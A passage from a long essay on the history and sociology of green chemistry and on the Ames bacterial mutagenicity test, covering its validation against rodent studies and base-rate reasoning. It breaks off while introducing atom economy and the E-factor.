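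To design a safer molecule, a chemist has to know what makes the existing one poisonous. Suppose one group of atoms gives a dye its colour, and the body turns another group into something that damages the liver. A chemist who knows this can replace the second group and keep the first. Chemists can also compare a new molecule with similar ones whose toxicity they know, or alter it so that the body absorbs less of it. These methods require some toxicology, which chemistry students had never had to learn. Anastas and Warner hoped to change that, and included exercises in their book.

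Only a few of the twelve principles of green chemistry deal directly with toxicity. Under three of them, chemists should choose syntheses that use and produce less toxic substances, design products that do their job with as little toxicity as possible, and avoid solvents or pick harmless ones. Two closely related principles concern products that break down safely after use and processes that are less likely to explode or leak. The rest cover topics such as waste, energy, catalysts and raw materials from plants. A chemist who develops catalysts can therefore follow one of the principles without knowing anything about toxicity.

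### A name, an institute and a journal

Kenneth Hancock, who directed the chemistry division of the National Science Foundation (NSF), made the early case for green chemistry to other chemists. He told *Science* in 1993 that every environmental problem humans had ever caused came from chemistry, but that "Any solution that you will devise will come from chemistry." He skilfully admitted the profession's guilt while offering it more work. He had also committed the NSF to the idea in 1992, after which it put $950,000 into a call for research on environmentally benign synthesis.

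Anastas took an unusual route to leading the movement, going straight from a chemistry PhD to the EPA, then to the White House science office and the field's own institute. Roberts (2005) remarks in *Creating Green Chemistry* that Anastas was not a practising chemist in the obvious sense. Other people did most of the laboratory work that showed his principles could work.

Roberts also checked the movement's account of its origins against the documents. Anastas said in a 2004 interview that the name "green chemistry" and its definition had existed since 1991. But the programme of the first Gordon Research Conference on the subject, in 1996, does not contain the term. The organizers called the meeting "Environmentally Benign Organic Synthesis", and the conference's online archive later filed it under "Green Chemistry". Anastas and his colleagues at the EPA may well have used the term among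 themselves as early as he said, but the two who had worked most closely with him had died, so Roberts could not ask them. The documents show that several names were in use for most of the 1990s and that "green chemistry" became the standard one after the 1998 book came out.

The book's definition also prevailed. It describes green chemistry as applying a set of principles to reduce or eliminate hazardous substances that chemists use or produce. This is slightly awkward because nobody can apply it without the list of principles. James Clark nevertheless copied the definition into his first editorial for *Green Chemistry*, the journal that Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry launched in 1999. A year later, guest editor Roger Sheldon offered his own version, which began with the efficient use of raw materials, preferably renewable ones, and put toxic substances last. He also reported that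 industry preferred to talk about sustainability because "green" sounded political.

The Green Chemistry Institute opened in 1997 as a non-profit partnership between the EPA, the University of North Carolina and several companies. In the early 2000s it became part of the American Chemical Society, the main professional body for chemists in the United States. This gave green chemistry a base in an organization with a very large membership and a lobbying operation. But Roberts thinks the move also quietened the movement's more radical members, who now had to work inside the organization they wanted to change.

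### A movement without a rival

In 2005, scholars of green chemistry disagreed about what it was. Woodhouse and Breyman (2005) treated it as a social movement, an unusual term for scientists and engineers doing their ordinary jobs. They argued that green chemists were a small minority in universities, government and companies, but were gradually winning converts and building institutions. They hoped these insiders might form coalitions with regulators and activists, and so change chemical technology in ways that outsiders could not.

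Roberts was much less hopeful. Green chemists wanted to change chemistry from inside and then be absorbed into it, whereas most of the movements that Frickel and Gross studied set up a rival to the accepted way of doing things. Several green chemists told Roberts that if people were still discussing green chemistry in twenty years, it would have failed. Their position was difficult because they had to be different enough from other chemists to deserve attention, but similar enough that nobody could dismiss them as not really chemists.

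Roberts concluded that the movement "simply is not working". Many chemists and executives praised it, but few made the changes it called for. People came to its conferences once and did not return. A 2003 study by RAND, a research institute, had examined 25 cases of cleaner chemical technology and found the field still at an early stage. Green chemists had also come to rely on industry. At one meeting a manager from a major company told Roberts, "We’re not going to do green chemistry because we’re good guys." Green chemists' argument had shifted from preventing pollution to saving money by preventing it.

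Roberts emphasizes an exchange at a 2005 conference. A speaker, Jeff Howard, criticized green chemists for not supporting a proposal to phase out chlorine in the chemical industry. Anastas replied that the movement's leaders had chosen to concentrate on properties, such as acute toxicity, rather than whole classes of chemicals. Roberts saw this as a failure of political will. That seems a little unfair, because the reply follows from the founding claim. If a hazard belongs to a particular molecule, banning everything that contains chlorine is a crude way to remove it. Still, the position is convenient for a movement that depends on the chemical industry's goodwill, because it never requires green chemists to oppose any part of that industry.

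Roberts reached this verdict only seven years after the book came out, relying on what Roberts saw and heard at a handful of meetings. Green chemistry then grew a great deal, but that addresses only one of Roberts's complaints. It doesn't show whether the people who joined were doing what the founders had asked, and nobody had yet asked many of them.

### What the label meant to the people who used it

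Maxim interviewed 70 green chemists about nine themes, from research practices to funding, and matched their answers to Frickel and Gross's four propositions only when she wrote them up. She reports that three of the four fit green chemistry well, but she had not designed the interviews to test the theory. Roberts had earlier compared green chemistry with the same propositions and got a different result.

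| Proposition | Roberts, on the United States | Maxim, on the United States and France |
|---|---|---|
| High-status scientists complain | Missing: the movement began in a government agency, and most people in it were young | Fits |
| Members can get resources | Journals accept the work, but little money is reserved for it | Fits |
| There are places to recruit | Plenty of conferences, but few people come back | Fits |
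| Framing gives members a shared identity | The biggest obstacle | Does not fit |

Roberts and Maxim reached the same view on identity from different evidence, which makes it the most secure result in the table. They disagree on the first proposition, though they describe much the same American events. Maxim's evidence is Hancock's senior post and the scale of the change the founders demanded, yet she also writes that Anastas owed his influence to the EPA, his charisma and hard work, not to his age or academic standing. Roberts has the better case for the United States, and Maxim for France, where well-established scientists did lead.

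Her evidence on recruitment is also mixed. American conferences changed some people's lives, and one chemist who met Anastas and Warner at a meeting was "immediately converted". But American university departments, which Frickel and Gross consider the most important places for recruitment, mostly did little to recruit people. Many American interviewees were the only green chemist in their department, or one of very few, and their universities were usually indifferent. Some small private colleges took up green chemistry because it attracted students.

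When Maxim asked chemists what the term "green chemistry" had changed in their work, many said it had changed little. They had already been studying catalysts, fuels from plants, or supercritical fluids (gases such as carbon dioxide under so much pressure that they dissolve things as a liquid does). One described the twelve principles as "more like a cover" for things that existed in the 1990s. Those who had changed something had mostly switched research topics. The only really new field that interviewees mentioned was the design of molecules to be harmless from the start. They seldom brought it up, although it was the founders' central idea.

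They also used "green" for many different things. A solvent might be called green because it came from maize, a process because it used up orange peel or rice husks, and a nanoparticle because it would let foresters spray less pesticide. One chemist said the meaning depended on the audience. Another defined green chemistry as something that performed better and cost less, and also happened to help the environment.

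Most of the chemists gave practical reasons for using the term. It helped them win grants, attract good students and manage their image as researchers. Some also found the problems new and exciting, and the field less crowded than older ones. Only a small minority described green chemistry as primarily a moral commitment. Maxim found no common identity that set the majority apart from other chemists, so the fourth proposition failed.

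How far this applies to green chemists in general is uncertain. Maxim says that her sample is not statistically representative. She found people by searching for the term online and in the literature, by asking interviewees for names and, in France, by going through a list of projects funded by a national agency's sustainable chemistry programme. The French interviews may therefore exaggerate how much the label was about money, because grant winners are likely to care about grants. Chemists in either country who designed safer molecules without using the label would also have been hard to find.

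### Toxicity as somebody else's job

Most of the chemists told Maxim that they ignored toxicology and had no training in it. The sampling problem strengthens this finding, because these chemists had chosen the green label and others were even less likely to study toxicity. Some interviewees thought toxicology was a separate science that chemists had no business doing. Hardly any of the French courses they described included it. David Constable, who directed the Green Chemistry Institute, said that major American research universities were "ferociously antagonistic" to teaching it.

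As a result, the safety of some of their green products was doubtful. Chemists had welcomed ionic liquids, salts that stay liquid at low temperatures, as replacements for toxic solvents that evaporate into the air, but some ionic liquids turned out to be toxic too. An American pointed out that the published recipe for polylactic acid, a plastic made from plants, uses a toxic tin catalyst. A French chemist who worked with nanoparticles admitted that the team had not yet thought about the particles' toxicity.

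Few of the chemists accepted the responsibility that Anastas and Warner had assigned to them. The rest argued that harm comes from how people use a substance, which a researcher cannot control. One mentioned Alfred Nobel and dynamite, and others blamed farmers who handle pesticides carelessly or patients who take too much paracetamol. In effect, they had gone back to thinking about risk and exposure, although the founders had tried to get them to consider the hazard of the substance itself.

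The objection is partly fair. A chemist who works out how plastics break down in sunlight has little idea what anyone will do with the result, and many substances go through years of industrial development before they reach a shop. But the objection fits basic research much better than it fits the design of a new solvent, where the chemist knows that people will breathe it. Maxim describes the founders' standard as procedural, meaning that chemists should organize their work to understand and limit toxicity as well as they can. The founders had not asked them to guarantee a harmless result.

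Even willing chemists had trouble working with toxicologists. Only 7 of the 36 French interviewees had ever worked with toxicologists or ecotoxicologists. An American chemist who tried to set up a collaboration found that each side wanted something the other considered dull. The chemist needed someone to test new substances, but toxicologists regarded routine testing as a service rather than research, and funding agencies were reluctant to pay for it for the same reason. The chemist also suspected that toxicologists publish more easily when a substance proves toxic, whereas green chemists hope it won't.

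Organic chemists often want a molecule to be reactive, but one interviewee noted that reactivity is usually what makes it toxic. Removing the hazard may therefore make the molecule useless.

The chemists who did work with toxicologists were mostly at well-known centres such as Berkeley and the University of Oregon, or close to Anastas, Warner and a few other leaders. So the founders' idea was workable, at least for people with the right colleagues, but it did not spread with the name "green chemistry". Chemists could adopt the name quickly, whereas learning toxicology took years and did little for a career in a chemistry department.

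### The French version

French chemists took up the term "green chemistry" about a decade later than the Americans, and for different reasons. Many had long worried about what they called the negative image of chemistry. In 2009 Gérard Férey, one of the country's most honoured chemists, told his colleagues that he no longer wanted their science associated only with factory fumes, and urged them to change public opinion. His remedy was better communication, while others thought that chemists should understand the public's objections or change what they did in the laboratory. Green chemistry appealed most to those who wanted to change laboratory practice, but anyone with a poor public image could use the name.

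In France, INRA, the national institute for agricultural research, was the first institution to invest in green chemistry. It redefined the term as chemistry based on plants, which suited its agricultural scientists. The first French reference book with the term in its title appeared in 2005, edited by an INRA scientist. It opened with the question of how best to use renewable carbon, and mentioned neither the twelve principles nor the American founders.

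The CNRS, France's largest organization for basic research, stayed closer to the original meaning of green chemistry. In 2006 the chemist Isabelle Rico-Lattes started a programme there that explicitly used the twelve principles and grew into a network of about 900 researchers. But the CNRS employed many ecologists and few toxicologists, so the programme brought chemists together with ecologists. From 2007 to 2013 the national research agency provided the main funding, about 9 million euros a year, and strongly encouraged partnerships with companies.

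By some measures, French green chemists did better than their American counterparts. The French interviewees worked in teams of three to several dozen people, and most said every chemist should take up green chemistry. Nearly all had projects with industry, and company contracts supplied an average of 28 percent of their teams' operating budgets. American interviewees reported little or no industry money for green chemistry.

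In the United States, green chemistry grew out of policy on toxic pollution, and toxicity was its founders' main concern. In France it grew out of farming, research funding and the reputation of chemists, and toxicity was never central. Yet by 2013 interviewees in both countries gave much the same answers about toxicity. This suggests that what happened to toxicology has a cause the two countries share. The most likely cause is the way universities train and judge chemists. One French chemist said of the laboratory's priorities that "what matters is metrics, metrics".

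### Three ways to sell twelve principles

Maxim spoke only to people who had accepted the green chemistry label. For *If Chemists Don't Do It, Who's Going To?* (2016), Howard-Grenville, Nelson and colleagues conducted 46 interviews with 38 chemists in three rounds between 2009 and 2015. In the last round, they sought out sceptics and people who did green work but avoided the name. They also read 84 editorials and commentaries, and built a database of 6,394 scientific papers that used the term or applied at least one of the principles.

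They found that advocates gave other chemists three different reasons to join, while keeping the principles the same. The first was that green chemistry was simply good chemistry, a source of new reactions and discoveries. One advocate described lectures with two minutes on how bad things were and 58 minutes on brilliant science. The second reason was moral: chemists have the power to wreck life and ought to use it to protect life. The third was practical: a teaching laboratory that uses safer chemicals needs fewer fume hoods, the ventilated cabinets that remove dangerous vapours, and so has room for more students.

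The argument about discovery appealed most to chemists when they were doing research, the moral argument when they taught students or spoke to the public, and the practical argument when they had a budget to balance. The same chemist might respond to all three at different times. Advocates knew this and adjusted what they said, a strategy one of them called "intellectual flypaper". They also did not ask anyone to follow all twelve principles, and an advocate in industry would tell reluctant colleagues that one or two were enough.

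The arguments for green chemistry began to conflict once people had joined. Because green chemistry spread quickly among teachers at colleges with small budgets, some researchers decided that it could not be serious science. The many minor papers did not reassure them. One chemist complained that the first few reactions in supercritical carbon dioxide were exciting, but nobody cared about the 57th.

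The moral and practical arguments conflicted over how far a chemist had to go. A company that makes PVC, a common plastic, will gladly cut its waste because waste costs money, but it will not listen to somebody who says that PVC itself is the problem. An interviewee called this green chemistry's "industrial glass ceiling". Companies resist when the founders' claim about intrinsic hazard threatens the product itself, which a cleaner process leaves unchanged.

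The moral argument also annoyed skilled chemists who knew how hard the problems were. They resented colleagues who seemed to accuse them of irresponsibility, and some called them "zealots". One researcher said that as soon as people connected a result with green chemistry, they stopped admiring it and began listing its environmental faults. This researcher therefore sent the less creative work to the green journals, where everything had to be perfect. Such criticism discourages the chemists whose work would most improve green chemistry's reputation.

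Advocates disagreed about how strictly to define green chemistry. Some wanted stricter standards and favoured life-cycle analysis, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. One wanted people to say "green-er chemistry", because every process does some damage. Others thought any single measure would exclude good work, and were happy for people to keep using the term in slightly different ways.

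Howard-Grenville and colleagues present all this as a change that chemists started themselves, without any outside trigger. Maxim comes close to the opposite conclusion, describing a research community that political forces created. They disagree largely because they looked at different things. No law obliged chemists to adopt the principles, so advocates had to persuade their colleagues one by one. But the advocates' first money and offices, and several of their leaders, came from government. Howard-Grenville and colleagues argue that if wider social change had been the cause, green chemistry would have appeared in the 1970s along with the environmental movement. But they also list the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 among that movement's achievements, and green chemistry appeared almost immediately after the Act.

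The sample has its own slant, because the first interviewees came through the professional contacts of the chemists on the research team. Several of these chemists worked at the University of Oregon, which a university news article describes as an early and influential contributor to green chemistry. Such contacts probably made the interviews both franker and more sympathetic. Jennifer MacKellar of the Green Chemistry Institute told Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) that the findings matched what she and her colleagues had seen. Her agreement is some evidence that the account is accurate, although she belongs to the same circle.

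### A wide label or an empty one

The evidence supports two readings. The hopeful one is that a loose label lets a practice spread through a whole discipline. Greve, who writes about organizations, argues that the mixed messages did little harm. In Greve's view, a political movement needs a consistent message, but a movement within an occupation only has to convince its members one at a time, and professionals are used to reconciling conflicting demands at work. Howard-Grenville and colleagues report 12,400 patented inventions, just under 4,800 academic papers and close to 1,000 innovations in industry in the ten years after the principles appeared.

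On the other reading, the label spread because adopting it required so little. Maxim's interviews show how it could lose its environmental meaning while the number of papers counted as green chemistry kept rising. Anyone who already worked on catalysts could call the work green chemistry without changing it. A count of papers that apply at least one of the principles will include this relabelled work along with work that chemists did change. Sociologists of science call such a label an umbrella term because researchers with little in common can use it to explain their work to funders.

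Probably far fewer chemists made the change seriously than the number of papers suggests. James Clark, the journal's first editor, was still disappointed nearly two decades after it began. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Greener chemistry* (2017), he said that the academics who did green chemistry seriously had grown from a very small number to "a somewhat bigger number but still a minority".

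Both readings are partly right, because they apply to different parts of what the founders wanted. Green chemistry spread wherever it fitted what chemists or their employers already had reason to do. Companies saved money by cutting waste, universities saved on fume hoods, and researchers could publish on new solvents. Some of these changes also mean that students and workers breathe fewer toxic vapours. But designing molecules to be harmless required chemists to learn another discipline for little reward, and most didn't. Because the term "green chemistry" was loosely defined, the field could drop this goal without anyone having to argue against it.

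A stricter label might not have saved green chemistry's original aim of designing out hazards. If the founders had required toxicology of everyone, most of Maxim's interviewees would probably have kept working on catalysts under another name. Solvents and teaching laboratories might then have changed more slowly, and the same few centres would still have been doing the toxicology. But a stricter label would have given an accurate count of how many chemists were designing out hazards.

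The twenty years that Roberts's interviewees allowed themselves have passed, and chemists are still discussing green chemistry. In May 2026 the journal published *Situated Green Chemistries* (Quadrelli, 2026), which proposes having several kinds of green chemistry and argues that chemists should say openly which values and circumstances shape their research. Quadrelli, a CNRS chemist in Lyon, describes a conference in Africa on building up materials research there. One speaker presented a way to exploit changes in electricity prices on overloaded grids as an answer to global warming. The work was sound, but about 750 million people, many of them in Africa, have no electricity at all.

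Quadrelli borrows the idea of "situated knowledge" from the scholar Donna Haraway, who holds that all knowledge depends on the context in which people produce it. In practice, chemists would state the motive behind a project. Readers could then see the differences that Maxim had to use interviews to find, and could at least tell whether a project had anything to do with toxicity. This would also make the label "green chemistry" even broader.

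Quadrelli suggests seven motives that a green chemist might declare, and invites others to add more. They include "Do No Harm", simple technologies that people can repair themselves, knowledge for its own sake, and research as a form of art. Quadrelli also counts toxicology among the disciplines that have enriched green chemistry, which is true of the leading centres but much less true of the chemists Maxim met. One chemist's proposal is weak evidence of where the whole field is going, but it shows how far a green chemist can now depart from the 1998 book while writing in the field's main journal.

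## Tests and metrics: how well the chemical fields measured harm

In the early 1970s, the accepted test for whether a chemical caused cancer was to give it to rodents for two years and look for tumours. A standard study needed groups of fifty or more males and females from two species, and some of the animals received the highest dose they could take without obvious illness. In the Distillations podcast episode *The Ames Test* (2024), the historian Angela Creager estimates that one study might have cost $250,000. At that price, testing all of the roughly 60,000 chemicals on the market would have cost $15 billion. Tests for inherited mutations were no more practical, because the most sensitive one required thousands of mice.

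### How the Ames test works

The biochemist Bruce Ames became interested in the problem in 1964, while reading a list of the ingredients in potato chips. He wondered whether any of them was a mutagen, and as far as he knew nobody had ever checked. In 1973, by then at the University of California, Berkeley, he published a test that used bacteria in place of mice and took two days. A laboratory runs it like this:

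1. Take a strain of *Salmonella* bacteria with a defect in one of the genes for making histidine, an amino acid they need to grow.
2. Mix about a hundred million of these bacteria with the chemical and an extract of rat liver.
3. Spread the mixture on a plate of jelly that contains only a trace of histidine, enough for a few rounds of division.
4. Keep the plate warm for two days. Most of the bacteria run out of histidine and stop growing. If a mutation happens to repair the defective gene in one of them, it can make its own histidine, and its descendants form a visible colony.
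5. Count the colonies and compare them with a plate that had no chemical, because a few bacteria always mutate back on their own.

If the plate without the chemical has 30 colonies and the plate with it has 300, the chemical has caused roughly 270 extra mutations that repair the gene, and the laboratory records it as a mutagen. The method can detect very rare mutations because each plate holds so many bacteria and the laboratory has to count only those that mutated.

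The *Salmonella* test includes liver extract because many chemicals damage DNA only after the body's enzymes alter them. Claxton, Umbuzeiro and DeMarini (2010), in *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay*, explain that earlier tests missed most known carcinogens for this reason, except a group that reacts with DNA directly. Heinrich Malling, a geneticist at Oak Ridge, first combined the test with liver extract and used it to show that dimethylnitrosamine, a known carcinogen, was also a mutagen. Ames then put the bacteria, the chemical and the extract on one plate, which made the procedure simple enough for routine use.

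Ames also made the bacteria more sensitive by weakening their ability to repair DNA and making their cell walls leakier, so more of a chemical could get in. Laboratories use several strains because each detects a particular kind of small change in DNA. None of them detects larger damage, such as a broken chromosome.

### Cheap enough for a new field

By the mid-1970s, commercial laboratories charged about $200 per chemical for the Ames test. At that price, testing all 60,000 chemicals would have cost $12 million. Technicians could also learn the method quickly, which suited a field that trained people in short courses. Ames never patented his strains, and he mailed them to anyone who asked. Claxton and colleagues report that more than 2,000 laboratories had requested the strains by the late 1970s. They also found 10,169 publications on the test, peaking at about 500 a year in the early 1980s.

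Researchers used the test to find mutagens in cigarette smoke, city air, river water and fried meat, which gave the field results to show the public. Yagi recalls that many talks at the 1973 meeting of Japan's new mutagen society were about AF-2, a common food preservative that had turned out to be a mutagen. The American campaigners had been warning about this kind of product since 1968.

The best-known American case was Tris, a flame retardant that manufacturers added to children's pyjamas after the government required them to resist fire. Arlene Blum, a biophysical chemist who worked with Ames, found that it was one of the strongest mutagens they had seen. She also found its breakdown products in the urine of a British girl who had worn American pyjamas. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned Tris from children's clothing in April 1977, but only after seeing early results from rodent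 studies that confirmed the suspicion raised by the bacterial test. That summer Blum bought about 20 more pairs of pyjamas and found that half of them contained a very similar chemical, which manufacturers then had to remove.

Scientists and officials hoped to screen every chemical on the market this way. Creager explains in Sabers en acció's *How and Why Mutagenicity Testing Became a Part of Environmental Science* (2025) that they never did, partly because industry resisted compulsory testing and partly because far more substances tested positive than anyone had expected. An admiring article, *The legacy of Bruce Ames and mitochondrial DNA mutagenicity* (2025), credits the test with dramatically reducing public exposure to carcinogens. This claim is hard to establish because nobody measured exposure before and after the test came into use.

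The evidence is better for drugs. Claxton and colleagues cite a survey of 525 marketed drugs in which 38, or 7 percent, were mutagenic in bacteria. In a random sample of 100 commercial chemicals, 22 percent were mutagenic. Claxton and colleagues think drug companies use the bacterial test early and drop the molecules that fail. But drugs and industrial chemicals differ in other ways, and the drug survey left out some types, including cancer drugs that kill cells, so screening may not explain the whole gap.

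### From 90 percent to 60 percent

A cheap test is useful for preventing cancer only if it identifies the chemicals that cause cancer. *Detection of carcinogens as mutagens in the Salmonella/microsome test* (McCann, Choi and colleagues, 1975) reported results for about 300 chemicals. It found that 156 of 174 carcinogens (90 percent) were mutagenic, while few of the supposed non-carcinogens were. Ames was a co-author, but other researchers also got high figures. *An evaluation of 6 short-term tests for detecting organic chemical carcinogens* (Purchase and colleagues, 1978) found that the bacterial test classified 93 percent of 120 chemicals correctly.

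Twelve years after McCann's paper, the results were much worse. Tennant and colleagues (1987), in *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays*, ran four short-term tests on 73 chemicals that had recently been through two-year rodent studies. One was the Ames test, and the other three measured mutations or chromosome damage in mouse and hamster cells. Each test agreed with the rodent results for about 60 percent of the chemicals. The four tests also tended to agree with one another, so combining them hardly improved on the Ames test alone.

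The famous 90 percent figure is the test's sensitivity, the share of carcinogens it flags. The 60 percent figure is its overall agreement with the rodent results, which also depends on its specificity, the share of non-carcinogens it clears. A companion paper, *Comparative evaluation of genetic toxicity patterns of carcinogens and noncarcinogens*, reports that the Ames test wrongly flagged 4 of 29 non-carcinogens, which gives a specificity of 25/29, or 0.86. The test detected "only about half" of the 44 carcinogens. For the overall agreement to be about 60 percent, it must have detected close to 20 of them, which makes the sensitivity about 0.45.

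| | Ames test positive | Ames test negative |
|---|---|---|
| 44 carcinogens | about 20 | about 24 |
| 29 non-carcinogens | 4 | 25 |

The table also shows why 60 percent is a poor summary. Since 44 of the 73 chemicals were carcinogens, calling every chemical a carcinogen would have been right 60 percent of the time. The Ames test was much more useful than that, because about 20 of the 24 chemicals it flagged were carcinogens in rodents, but it missed about 24 of the 44 carcinogens. Tennant said a decade later that people had overreacted to the paper.

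Still, sensitivity had fallen by half. The main reason is probably the choice of chemicals. According to a report from the US National Academies, researchers first validated the test on known animal carcinogens, and only later used it to screen chemicals with unknown effects. The known carcinogens came largely from a few families that scientists had studied for decades, such as aromatic amines and polycyclic hydrocarbons, and the test works very well on these. Claxton and colleagues note that it works less well on others, including chlorinated compounds. Ames was also still improving his strains while he tried them on known carcinogens, so he may have partly fitted the test to the chemicals he then used to judge it.

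The National Toxicology Program, the federal programme behind the later rodent studies, gave the tests a much fairer trial by running the two kinds side by side without knowing how either would turn out. It found a sizable group of chemicals that caused tumours without damaging DNA, which no mutation test can detect, however much it is improved. It also identified a good number of chemicals that caused no tumours in a full rodent study. The early studies had lacked such chemicals because scientists seldom publish negative results, so it had been hard to find out how often the tests raised false alarms.

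A test's measured accuracy also depends on the rule for calling a result positive, because a looser rule can detect more carcinogens at the expense of more false positives. When statisticians applied their own criteria to 48 chemicals from the federal programmes, the Ames test was positive for 21 of 23 carcinogens but negative for only 9 of 25 non-carcinogens.

Rodent tests are also an imperfect measure. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, found that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species does so in a second only about 75 percent of the time. There is little reason to expect bacteria to predict cancer in mice better than rats do. How well bacterial or rodent tests predict cancer in people is mostly unknown.

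More recent results still depend heavily on which chemicals are tested. In *A Novel Strategy to Predict Carcinogenicity of Antiparasitics* (2017), bacterial tests agreed with the rat results for 15 of 16 antiparasitic drugs and with the mouse results for 11 of 14. This is encouraging, but the samples are very small. For nitrosamines, the family that includes Malling's dimethylnitrosamine, regulators have worried about missed carcinogens. *Ames test study designs for nitrosamine mutagenicity testing* (2023) recounts an early study in which 9 of 18 carcinogenic nitrosamines tested negative, and discusses whether the solvent or the species the liver came from caused those results. Raitano, Pronk and Battistelli (2026), in *Variability and uncertainty of data from genotoxicity test guidelines*, want anyone who validates a new method to allow for the variability of the older data. A new test may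 look wrong because it failed to match an older result that would not have been reproduced.

### What a positive result means

Even if we knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, they would not tell us how worried to be about a chemical that tests positive. That depends on how common carcinogens are among the chemicals being tested, which statisticians call the base rate. The formula is:

chance that a flagged chemical is a carcinogen = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

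Here are the results for 1,000 chemicals, using a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.86:

| | 60% are carcinogens | 10% are carcinogens |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinogens flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Harmless chemicals flagged | 56 | 126 |
| **Chance that a flagged chemical is a carcinogen** | **83%** | **26%** |
| Carcinogens missed | 330 | 55 |
| Harmless chemicals cleared | 344 | 774 |
| **Chance that a cleared chemical is a carcinogen** | **49%** | **7%** |

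The first column resembles Tennant's 73 chemicals, many of which agencies had reason to suspect. A positive result there is strong evidence that a chemical is a carcinogen, but after a negative result the chemical is still about as likely as not to be one. In the second column, the same test with the same accuracy is wrong about most of the chemicals it flags. Frederick de Serres had asked a meeting in 1974 whether regulators could rely on a test that flagged 85 percent of carcinogens and 10 percent of harmless chemicals, but nobody had a standard for deciding. If 10 percent of the chemicals tested were carcinogens, slightly more than half of that test's positives would be false alarms.

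Nobody knows the base rate for chemicals in general. Under 2 percent of marketed chemicals had been through the two-year rodent test, according to *Genomic Models of Short-Term Exposure Accurately Predict Long-Term Chemical Carcinogenicity* (Gusenleitner, Auerbach and colleagues, 2014). We can try to estimate the base rate from the random sample in which 22 of 100 commercial chemicals were mutagenic. With the sensitivity and specificity above, a base rate of about 26 percent would produce 22 positives. But a sample of 100 is so small that the true rate could easily be as low as a few percent or as high as about half.

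This uncertainty matters less to a drug company than to a regulator. A company with hundreds of candidate molecules can drop every one that tests positive and lose little if some were harmless. A regulator who bans a product already on sale has to defend the decision to its manufacturers. The test works best as a cheap first step for deciding what to investigate further. Claxton and colleagues recommend using it this way and compare it to a doctor's stethoscope.

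### Why Ames changed his mind

In the 1970s Ames wanted to find the mutagens in the environment and keep people away from them. He fought companies over hair dyes and Tris, and environmentalists regarded him as a hero. By the mid-1980s he was telling them on television that their fear of synthetic chemicals was overblown.

Ames gave two main reasons, the first of which came from his own test. Scientists around the world tried it on whatever they had on hand and sent him the results, which repeatedly showed mutagens in edible plants. Plants make toxic chemicals to defend themselves against insects. Ames estimated that people eat about 10,000 times more of these natural pesticides than of artificial ones, so he thought it made little sense to worry about a few parts per billion of the artificial kind.

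His second reason was that about half of the chemicals tested in rodents, including natural ones, caused cancer. Ames and his colleague Lois Gold argued in 1990 that the huge doses used in these tests were largely responsible. A nearly toxic dose injures tissue, the surviving cells divide to replace the lost ones, and dividing cells have more opportunities to mutate. If so, a dose too small to injure tissue might be harmless. Ames, who had begun by looking for hazards, now insisted on asking about risk. He still thought that smoking and heavy exposure at work were dangerous.

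One critic complained on television that Ames was in effect telling people to ignore anything less dangerous than smoking. Creager makes a more scientific point in Distillations' episode, that people have eaten plants for a very long time and have evolved ways to repair the damage, whereas many synthetic chemicals are new to the body. This is a reasonable ground for caution, but the argument is stronger for some foods than others, since most of the world has eaten tomatoes and potatoes for only a few centuries. DNA repair also responds to the kind of damage, regardless of whether a natural or synthetic chemical caused it.

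Other critics looked for a political explanation. Blum thought a libertarian colleague had drawn Ames towards the free-market economist Milton Friedman, though she also blamed environmentalists who had misrepresented his work. Ames said he had always been sceptical of the left. He also said he took no money from industry, because nobody would have believed him if he had. Industry still found him useful, and a chemical manufacturers' official quoted him at length in a speech. An employee of the tobacco company Philip Morris asked in a confidential memo whether there was any way to get him on their side.

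Ames's motives don't settle whether he was right. His argument about plants is a good reason not to ban a chemical simply because it is a mutagen. It is much weaker as general reassurance, because we can't infer the dose or potency of a particular flame retardant from the mutagens in cabbage. The figure of one half also needs care, since scientists tend to choose suspicious chemicals for expensive studies. Ames's own standard, that the amount matters, supports what he did about Tris. Tris made up 5 to 10 percent of the weight of the pyjamas, and children absorbed it through their skin.

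### The aim that cancer displaced

All these validation studies tested whether mutagens cause cancer. The geneticists who founded the field had worried more about inherited mutations. The Ames test could in principle have screened for either risk, because a chemical that mutates bacteria may also damage DNA in other cells, whether in the lung or in sperm.

Cancer had practical advantages as a research topic. Congress greatly increased the National Cancer Institute's budget in 1971, and the institute was already paying for tests on hundreds of chemicals. Voters feared cancer for themselves and their families, whereas most of the people inherited mutations might harm had not been born. Cancer researchers could also check a new test against hundreds of chemicals with known effects in animals. There was no comparable list for inherited damage, because the mouse experiments were so large. So the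 field's most successful test became known as a test for carcinogens, even though the Environmental Mutagen Society had at first been reluctant to take up cancer.

In his 2019 history of the society, DeMarini wrote that after fifty years it had still not met one objective, identifying human germ-cell mutagens. Scientists had shown long before that radiation and many chemicals cause inherited mutations in flies and mice. To identify a chemical that does this in people, they would have to show that it reaches the ovaries or testes, that it causes mutations that escape repair, and that the children of exposed parents have more new mutations than other children.

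The last step is the hardest because every child is born with about 60 or 70 mutations that neither parent has, and each extra year of the father's age adds one or two. If a food preservative added one more, researchers could easily mistake its effect for a small difference in the fathers' ages. To detect the effect, they would have to sequence the DNA of a great many families and know what the parents ate before conception. This was close to impossible until sequencing became cheap.

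Sequencing has since produced the best human evidence. In 2022 Joanna Kaplanis and colleagues reported in *Nature* on 21,879 families with rare genetic diseases. They found 12 people with two to seven times the expected number of new mutations. In five of these families, the father's chemotherapy before conception was probably a key cause. This finding confirms that chemicals can cause heritable mutations in people, as the founders feared. But many chemotherapy drugs work by damaging DNA, and patients receive them in large doses, so the finding doesn't support the still unproven claim that preservatives or pesticides cause such mutations at ordinary exposures.

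### What green chemists counted

Genetic toxicologists could check their test against rodent results, which could prove it wrong. Green chemistry's most popular measures have no such check because they count materials and leave out harm.

Chemists had traditionally judged a reaction by its yield, the amount of product they got as a percentage of the most they could have got. As Maxim explains, Anastas thought this insufficient because it ignores the cost of treating waste and controlling pollution. A reaction can have a perfect yield and still produce more waste than product. Two newer measures deal with this. The chemist Barry Trost proposed atom economy in 1991:

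atom economy = mass of the product ÷ mass of all the reactants that go into it

Around the same time Roger Sheldon proposed the E-factor:

E-factor = mass of waste ÷ mass of product

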